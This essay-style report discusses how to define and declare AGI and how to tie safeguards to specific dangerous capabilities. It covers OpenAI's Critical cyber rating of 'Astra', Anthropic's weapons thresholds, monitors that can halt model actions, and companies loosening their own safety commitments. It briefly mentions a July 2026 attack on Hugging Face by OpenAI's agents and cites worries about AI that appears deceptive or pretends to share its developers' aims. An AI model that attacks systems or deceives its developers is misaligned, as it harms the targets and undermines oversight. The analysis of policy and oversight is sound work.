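If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. At these odds, Brundage should expect to come out ahead only if he thinks the chance of eight successes is above 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%. They say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and warn readers not to infer anything about Marcus's. They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality.

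A panel of judges, whom both men must accept, decides the bet and may take months. The judges consider whether a task is feasible at a modest cost, defined as roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, even if nobody has built a product that does it. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some extent, but ten completely separate systems would not count. One reader asked how a machine should handle a film that leaves a question open. The reply was that the judges have broad discretion, and that a good answer might be "hard to say", with considerations on each side. An automatic marker with only one answer in its key could not mark such a response as correct.

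AI would reach the required score of eight only very late, and probably no living person could reach it. A system that could do all the tasks set at the level of ordinary adults and experts would score six. It would still need two of the remaining four to win the bet for Brundage, such as writing a Pulitzer-standard book and making a Nobel-standard discovery.

A lucky success could also mislead the judges. A reader commenting on Marcus and Brundage's bet noticed that it doesn't require repeated success, so one legal brief without invented cases might be enough. A developer could keep submitting briefs until one had no invented cases, much as it could rerun an exam until its model passed. Marcus and Brundage addressed this for the mathematics task by amending it to require the system to convert proofs from 20 papers in different fields and get all 20 right.

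After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks, according to a Physics Forums discussion, *On Progress Toward AGI*. This doesn't show that AI systems failed all ten, because some tasks may never have been tried. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might do fairly well at learning new video games, although the ARC-AGI-3 games were turn-based puzzles and the bet requires "almost any" game.

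In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a test whose content nobody knows beforehand. The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with an internet connection, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls while getting feedback. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

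Ng's test covers some of what Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) misses, since a system that forgot its training by the next day would fail. Ng also argues that developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see, which they can't do when the judge invents the task. He mainly wants to reduce hype, and he would welcome a competition that every system failed. He thinks hype leads students to avoid whole fields and executives to plan around abilities that won't arrive in time.

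Passing on one job is weak evidence of generality, though, and Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system must pass. Suppose a system can do 80% of remote jobs as well as a skilled person. It has an 80% chance of passing on one job picked at random, but only an 11% chance of passing on all of ten. A company could therefore game the test by entering many short competitions and advertising the one it passed, or by finding a judge who likes easy jobs. The number of jobs also affects how early a system would pass. A system might pass at call-centre work years before one passes at ten varied jobs, but even the first pass could come too late to warn call-centre workers, since by then employers would be able to buy the system that passed.

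Ng's test also costs far more than an exam, and nobody can rerun it exactly. An organiser could at least announce the number of jobs in advance, have several judges mark the work without knowing which candidate was the machine, and publish recordings.

### Whether AGI has to do what most people can't

Some of the bet's first readers complained, as Forrester later did, that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Very few people can write an Oscar-standard screenplay. If an AI must be able to write one to count as general, it seems to follow that most people aren't generally intelligent either.

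Marcus can answer that the classic definition covers roughly anything cognitive that a human can do, including work that wins Nobel prizes. The two sides disagree about whether "a human" in that definition means a single ordinary person or all people taken together.

Comparing AI with a typical adult fits the ordinary meaning of general intelligence better, because we attribute general intelligence to people who have never made a discovery. Comparing it with the best scientists matters more to someone who wants to know whether AI could take over scientific research, since a machine that reasons like a typical adult won't replace the best physicists. For most jobs, the useful comparison is with a competent worker in that occupation. A system that matched the median accountant, the median translator and the median engineer would have a wider range of skills than any person alive, although half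 of each profession would still be better at their own work.

How hard an exam should be also depends on whom AI is being compared with. If the standard is an ordinary adult, as in the ten-ability definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, HLE is much too hard. The right test would be broad and mostly easy, with severe penalties for failing at things nearly everyone can do. If the standard is humanity as a whole, HLE's difficulty is about right, but the exam would need to be combined with equally hard tests of writing, invention and long projects. Under either standard, a very hard test of short answers should not decide the matter alone.

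### Levels in place of a line

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can perform. It divides performance into five levels above "no AI" instead of using a single comparison.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
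| Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rate both narrow and general AI systems by how well they perform. A chess program can be superhuman at one narrow task, but a general system's level depends on its performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rated the leading language models of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". They thought that "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

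They graded autonomy separately, according to how much a person hands over to the system. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) uses a similar distinction to explain why people misunderstand one another. Some mean an AI that can write, program and operate a computer under a person's supervision. Others mean one that they could leave to work alone, like a trusted employee. Infobae thinks Brockman very probably meant the first kind when he welcomed the public to the AGI era.

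A scale can give several signals instead of one, and a government could prepare more as systems climbed. But someone still has to decide what share of tasks a system must perform at a given level to earn that rating. Suppose a system reaches Expert on 40% of tasks, Competent on another 40% and only Emerging on the rest. If it must reach a level on every task, it is rated Emerging. If 80% of tasks are enough, it is Competent, and if 40% are enough, it is Expert. A developer could choose whichever share or set of tasks gave the highest rating. Morris and colleagues described what a good set of tests would need but didn't supply one, so outsiders can't yet reproduce a rating on the scale.

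### Scoring the definitions themselves

Aguilera Briones set out to judge definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a public dispute. The framework gives each one a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on whether a system had passed;
- whether the definition requires breadth, over areas fixed before anyone sees the results;
- whether it states if the system has to act on its own or may rely on a person's prompts;
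- whether it states whom or what the system has to match;
- whether results stay comparable when someone revises the test.

A separate, unscored review covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones then grouped current definitions by what they count as an achievement and scored one example from each group.

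| Family | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing workers (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Graded scale (*Levels of AGI*) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human mental tests (the ten abilities) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
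| Learning new skills (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The first family is the easiest to manipulate. Aguilera Briones tests it on the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim doesn't specify the tasks, so whoever makes it can pick ones that give the verdict they want. For example, GPT-5 earned 57% across all ten abilities, but 97% (29 points out of 30) on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. Someone who tested only those three could announce that it matched a well-educated adult.

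That doesn't make the lenient definition wrong. Aguilera Briones accepts that one can openly argue that an AI that does most of what people pay an educated adult to do shouldn't also need an adult's memory. Under the framework, the problem is using the demanding phrase "well-educated adult" while applying a much easier test.

One person chose the definitions, assigned the marks and ran the demonstration, and Aguilera Briones concedes that nobody has checked whether other judges would agree. Some marks look generous. ARC-AGI gets a "high" for breadth although its puzzles are all fairly similar, a criticism the paper mentions. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025, and Astra has since beaten the low ARC-AGI-2 scores the paper cites as a reason not to certify AGI.

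By these criteria, an exam rule with a fixed edition and pass mark would probably do better than the announcements of September 2026. The questions stay the same, and a program can mark the answers. The rule deserves some credit for breadth because the exam's makers chose a wide range of subjects in advance, though all the questions are of one kind. It would do badly on autonomy, which the exam doesn't test. The pass mark is definite, but without reliable human scores nobody knows what level of human ability it corresponds to.

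Someone with a different purpose would rate the definitions differently. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger protective measures early can reasonably accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in one meant to settle an argument. A rule that uses one threshold for both purposes will serve at least one of them badly.

### The case against declaring AGI at all

Some researchers want people to stop treating AGI as something one can reach. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus. Researchers seem to be working towards one goal but mean different things by it, and choices about which abilities matter, and to whom, are mistaken for technical ones. Blili-Hamelin's group would prefer several specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them.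 If they are right, even a fair panel could not discover whether AGI had arrived, but could only favour some people's priorities over others'.

*The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) uses formal definitions to reach a similar conclusion, that a system is general only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of success and a budget. Suppose an AI accountant gets 95% of routine cases right and 40% of unusual ones. At a firm where 90% of cases are routine, it gets 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% right, but at one where half are routine, it gets 67.5%. With a pass mark of 80%, it would pass only at the first firm.

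The argument rules out an absolute declaration of AGI, but a panel could still publish a list of tasks and declare a system general with respect to that list. We already call people fit or well educated without a list of tasks that everyone accepts. Headlines about the panel's declaration would probably leave out the qualification.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on practical grounds that an announcement of AGI would not help a business or a government decide what to do next. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences. They see no comparable threshold of ability at which AI would suddenly transform the economy, because firms need years to build products around a new technology and to change how people work.

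They are right that an announcement leaves the practical decisions open. But the argument from slow adoption is weaker for misuse and accidents. For example, the attack on Hugging Face by agents in July 2026 did not depend on thousands of firms reorganising first.

Defenders of a declaration can reply that people will use the word no matter what researchers recommend. Sam Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, but as The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI signed the agreement with Microsoft that depended on the term two months later. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Infobae, the new word covers exactly what federal law already called artificial intelligence, and the order gave officials until 28 November to propose a legal definition. The day after the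 order, the governor of California told state agencies to keep the old term.

If people are going to keep using the term "AGI" anyway, a poor public definition may be better than a private one that a company can change when it suits. Dropping the term doesn't solve the problem by itself. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and have said they will "define what that means" when the time comes. Critics of AGI as a goal could make the same complaint about this goal.

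A modest rule would be to ignore any declaration that doesn't specify the tasks, the human comparison and who checked the result. Journalists and investors could apply it without agreeing on what AGI is, and it would have ruled out Huang's announcement in September. But it wouldn't help anyone decide which properly documented declaration to accept.

The reply is more convincing about public debate than about contracts. OpenAI and Microsoft had a lot of money at stake, an agreed definition of AGI and a panel to apply it, but they still replaced the AGI condition with dates. OpenAI's payments now run through 2030 and Microsoft's licence through 2032, whether or not anyone declares AGI before then.

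## Acting on specific capabilities without declaring AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with dates in their agreement because it was about payments and licences. Dates don't work for safety measures, because nobody knows in advance when a model will learn to hack into a bank. Another approach is to tie each precaution to the ability that makes it necessary. A model that can help a novice build a weapon needs safeguards against that, whether or not it can do an accountant's job.

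### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a named capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can talk someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests this might mean giving a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, more than a 10% chance of success. A developer with such a model would have to ensure that determined users couldn't get this help and that terrorists couldn't steal its weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy.

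Nobody can run the ideal test, which would be to let novices try to make a real weapon. Instead, people can attempt similar laboratory steps with a harmless microbe, or a human expert can play the part of the AI so that testers learn where advice helps most. In 2024, most testers used simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. These resemble the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), but they can only help rule out a dangerous capability, not establish one. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the work, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be dangerous, and one that does well needs a harder test.

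People who disagree about the future of AI can sign the same commitment to start safeguards when a specific capability arrives. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the safeguards to start then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little beyond some testing.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can do either of the following:

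- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a goal.

A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

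OpenAI began preparing for models with High cybersecurity risk before any model reached that level. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise, and in November a later model scored 76%. By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could be High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. Astra reached the next threshold about seven months later.

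| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement of Astra | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules; monitored all its use as an agent |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models; kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No new judgement | Restarted the large run under new security requirements |
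| 1 September | Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

The first step came faster than any legislature could act. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. But the training pause was also a response to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so Astra's test results only partly explain it.

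OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate trials run by experts, it built an attack that started when a browser opened a web file, then escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

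OpenAI then released the model anyway, which the framework allows if the safeguards are good enough. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still get at least one answer 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore added classifiers that look for abuse and monitors that can stop the model's actions. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later.

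An HLE threshold would have been little help here. Astra scored lower on HLE than three Anthropic models, and OpenAI could not have inferred from its score that the model could break out of a browser.

### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic also uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can provide the much rarer expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

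Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found only modest differences between it and Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that it had also judged to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit the newer model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts.

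Opus 5.5 therefore has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. These can block legitimate work, so affected biologists can apply for verified access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic also sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Assessing each capability separately lets a developer apply some safeguards to a model without applying all of them. Anthropic could apply safeguards against known weapons to Opus 5.5 while leaving out those meant for a model that can invent new ones. A rule with one pass mark on Humanity's Last Exam would start either every planned measure or none.

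### Acting when a capability can't be ruled out

Under the exam rule, nothing happens until a system has shown its ability by passing. OpenAI reversed this burden of proof with its statement of 7 August, because it acted when it could no longer show that Astra lacked a dangerous ability. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help with weapons, so it released the model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

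A rule that requires proof that a model has reached a threshold applies at a higher score than a precautionary rule, which applies once this cannot be ruled out. The gap between them depends on the exam's margin of error. Scale AI's margin for its top HLE result is about two points either way, so with a threshold of 55%, the precautionary rule applies from about 53% and the rule requiring proof from about 57%. The gap is much wider on a small test. With 20 questions and a threshold of 50%, the two rules apply from roughly 30% and 70%.

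The reversal also makes weak testing less useful to a developer. If a rule requires proof of ability, a company can avoid burdensome duties by testing at a low effort setting or not testing at all. If the company must instead show that the model lacks the ability, a careless test doesn't help, because a skilled attacker might get more out of the model than the tester did. OpenAI's framework requires tests with the strongest settings and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats even those results as a lower limit on what someone could get the model to do.

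Taken literally, though, the standard would apply to every model. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, since better prompts or tools may reveal one later. So someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough. Anthropic's CB-2 judgement shows only that Anthropic considers the weaknesses it found in Opus 5.5 serious enough, not that the model could never help to develop a new weapon.

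By the cost rule, it makes sense to act despite doubt when a measure would do much less harm than it would prevent. Pausing some work for a few weeks probably meets that condition if the danger is a wave of attacks on hospitals and power stations. But the drawbacks aren't trivial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also warns that the company's checks will sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including work by people defending computer systems.

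OpenAI later went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Developers would then have to justify continuing even if no test had raised an alarm. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that nobody can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

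### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of some AI models without requiring any test of ability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass this threshold. It must also test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold.

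A common approximation makes the threshold easy to check:

> training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Developers train a model on pieces of text called tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. With 120 billion parameters, it takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The developer chooses the numbers of parameters and tokens before training begins, so it can prepare for its duties in advance.

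The threshold also applies early, so an institution that used it wouldn't wait too long to act. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and even its successor GPT-4o scored only 2.7% on HLE.

But the number of operations used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training, and the count leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, which can raise scores considerably. The threshold will therefore cover some unremarkable models and miss some dangerous ones. That is acceptable for a duty to notify and test, which can be a first step in finding out whether stronger measures are needed. Crossing the threshold would be a poor reason to stop a company from developing a model.

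OpenAI has since proposed a different general measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and they want each company to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes a limit. The limits would rely on a mix of tests, but largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because the company calculated them with internal code. Perplexity may be a closer measure of ability than a count of operations, but as proposed it would be much harder to check.

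### Dangerous-capability tests also run out

Saturation affects these tests as well as academic exams. Once Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the benchmark couldn't measure how far Astra's abilities exceeded the test, or show whether the next model was more dangerous. OpenAI's replacement benchmark used only 20 flaws, and each will become less useful for testing as people discuss it online.

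Anthropic has a similar problem. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the model saturated many of them and that the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low involved judgement calls. In *Claude Opus 5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated, that the company was "going on vibes", and that he saw no sign it was fixing this.

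Saturation does less harm under a "cannot rule out" standard, because once a model passes every easy test, no result shows that it lacks the capability, and the precautions should begin. This works for the first threshold but less well for the next, because a developer that has run out of tests must either apply the strongest measures to every new model or rely on expert opinion. Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 depends partly on such opinion. It may well be right, but it gives outsiders less to check than an exam score would.

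A threshold can also be in the wrong place. The attack on Hugging Face did not involve Astra, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so a model can cause a serious incident without reaching the top threshold. OpenAI said that before the incident its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test in which a model used tools. It believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, it had suitable protections but didn't use them in its own tests.

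### Developers judge their own models and change the rules

OpenAI itself wrote the definition of Critical, tested Astra against it and designed the safeguards. It then decided they were good enough, only 25 days after first raising the alarm about Astra. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of senior staff makes recommendations and the company's leaders can reject them, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI brings in outside testers if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and they are "available and feasible". The promised halt at Critical ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company has considerable control over how long it lasts.

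OpenAI lost time and money by rating its own model Critical, so self-assessment has some value. But it is hard to know what the company would have done if a rival had been about to release an equally capable model.

The commitments have changed repeatedly. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI allowed further development only if a model's risk was "high" or lower once safeguards were in place. The 2025 version replaced this rule with the promise to halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter ailabwatch described the new version as clearly better organised but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about how sure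 OpenAI has to be that they work.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the planned revision on 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level. Learning from an incident is a good reason to rewrite a rule. But agreeing on an action in advance saves people from negotiating it under pressure, and OpenAI lost some of this advantage by leaving the revision until a model might already have reached the threshold.

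Anthropic more directly weakened its main commitment, which was to pause deployment or development as needed until the required safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy also puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

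Anthropic later reworded CB-2 as well. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but replacing a world-leading specialist sounds harder than assisting a team, so a model might meet the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

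A serious argument for allowing exceptions is that if one careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the most capable models may end up with the companies that take the fewest precautions. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause for this, and OpenAI has a limited version. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it has to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's condition is looser, because companies in a close race normally have no significant lead. If every company adopted it, none would have to pause during a close race, when a joint pause would matter most.

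Companies can still pause without having pledged to. OpenAI did so in August, and Anthropic told TechCrunch that it had delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom. But because companies are free to skip such pauses, neither the public nor competitors can base plans on them.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that companies should pause because models have now met or nearly met all of them. Nobody agreed to that list in advance, and a list written afterwards can easily include only the events that happened. Still, the post is right that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. When developers rewrite thresholds every year, each new version may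 start from what has already become normal.

### What outside auditors could fix

An independent auditor could deal with several of these problems. It could check that a developer tested the strongest version of its model with good tools, rerun some of the tests, and look at evidence kept confidential for safety reasons. It could also try to break the safeguards before release. Whenever a developer changes a threshold, the auditor could apply the earlier wording and publish whether the model would have crossed it. That would make it harder to avoid a duty through a revision like the one to CB-2.

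Some outside testing already takes place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the evaluators that tested the model before release. But a tester that depends on the developer's invitation may hesitate to publish a damaging result, and it usually can't insist on seeing more than the developer chooses to share. An auditor would need a legal right to information and protection from dismissal by the company it audits.

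Auditors can't create a test that nobody knows how to build, or hold a company to a promise it has withdrawn unless the promise is law. Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments to lead to industry standards and then regulation, which he could imagine happening as soon as two years after he wrote. This has partly happened. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so ignoring a commitment is riskier, but the developers still write the frameworks and can amend them.

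### Effects on jobs and schools

Thresholds for weapons and hacking leave out most of what people expect AGI to change. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A slow loss of entry-level jobs could cost more than that amount over a decade, but it wouldn't be immediate and might be possible to remedy. Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and that it may be better to respond to such problems as they appear.

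Whether a firm stops hiring junior accountants depends on how accurate an AI system is, whether it can remember a client's affairs, what it costs, who is liable for its mistakes and how quickly the firm reorganises. A bookkeeping test would measure only accuracy. Decisions in education also depend on several factors, but a simple test can settle some narrow ones. For example, a school can give its own homework to a chatbot and move the assignment into the classroom if the chatbot gets a good mark. That test costs almost nothing, but a ministry can't use it to decide what children should learn for a working life that ends in the 2070s.

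A trigger for these effects could be based on social conditions. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, describes a proposal to decide in advance which policies would follow which conditions, including demonstrated harms as well as model capabilities. For example, a government could promise to pay for extra apprenticeships if employment among young people in exposed occupations fell 10% below that of their peers and stayed there for six months. The promise wouldn't depend on whether AI had caused the fall, which economists might still be disputing.

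Such a trigger responds only after people have been hurt. If the figures take three months to appear, the fall has to last six months and the apprenticeships take a year to organise, help arrives 21 months after the decline reaches 10%. A government could cut that to about nine months by finding employers and drafting the contracts beforehand. The gap Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen measured in August 2026 was already 19% in the occupations most exposed to AI, so in this example the government would need to have begun that work by now.
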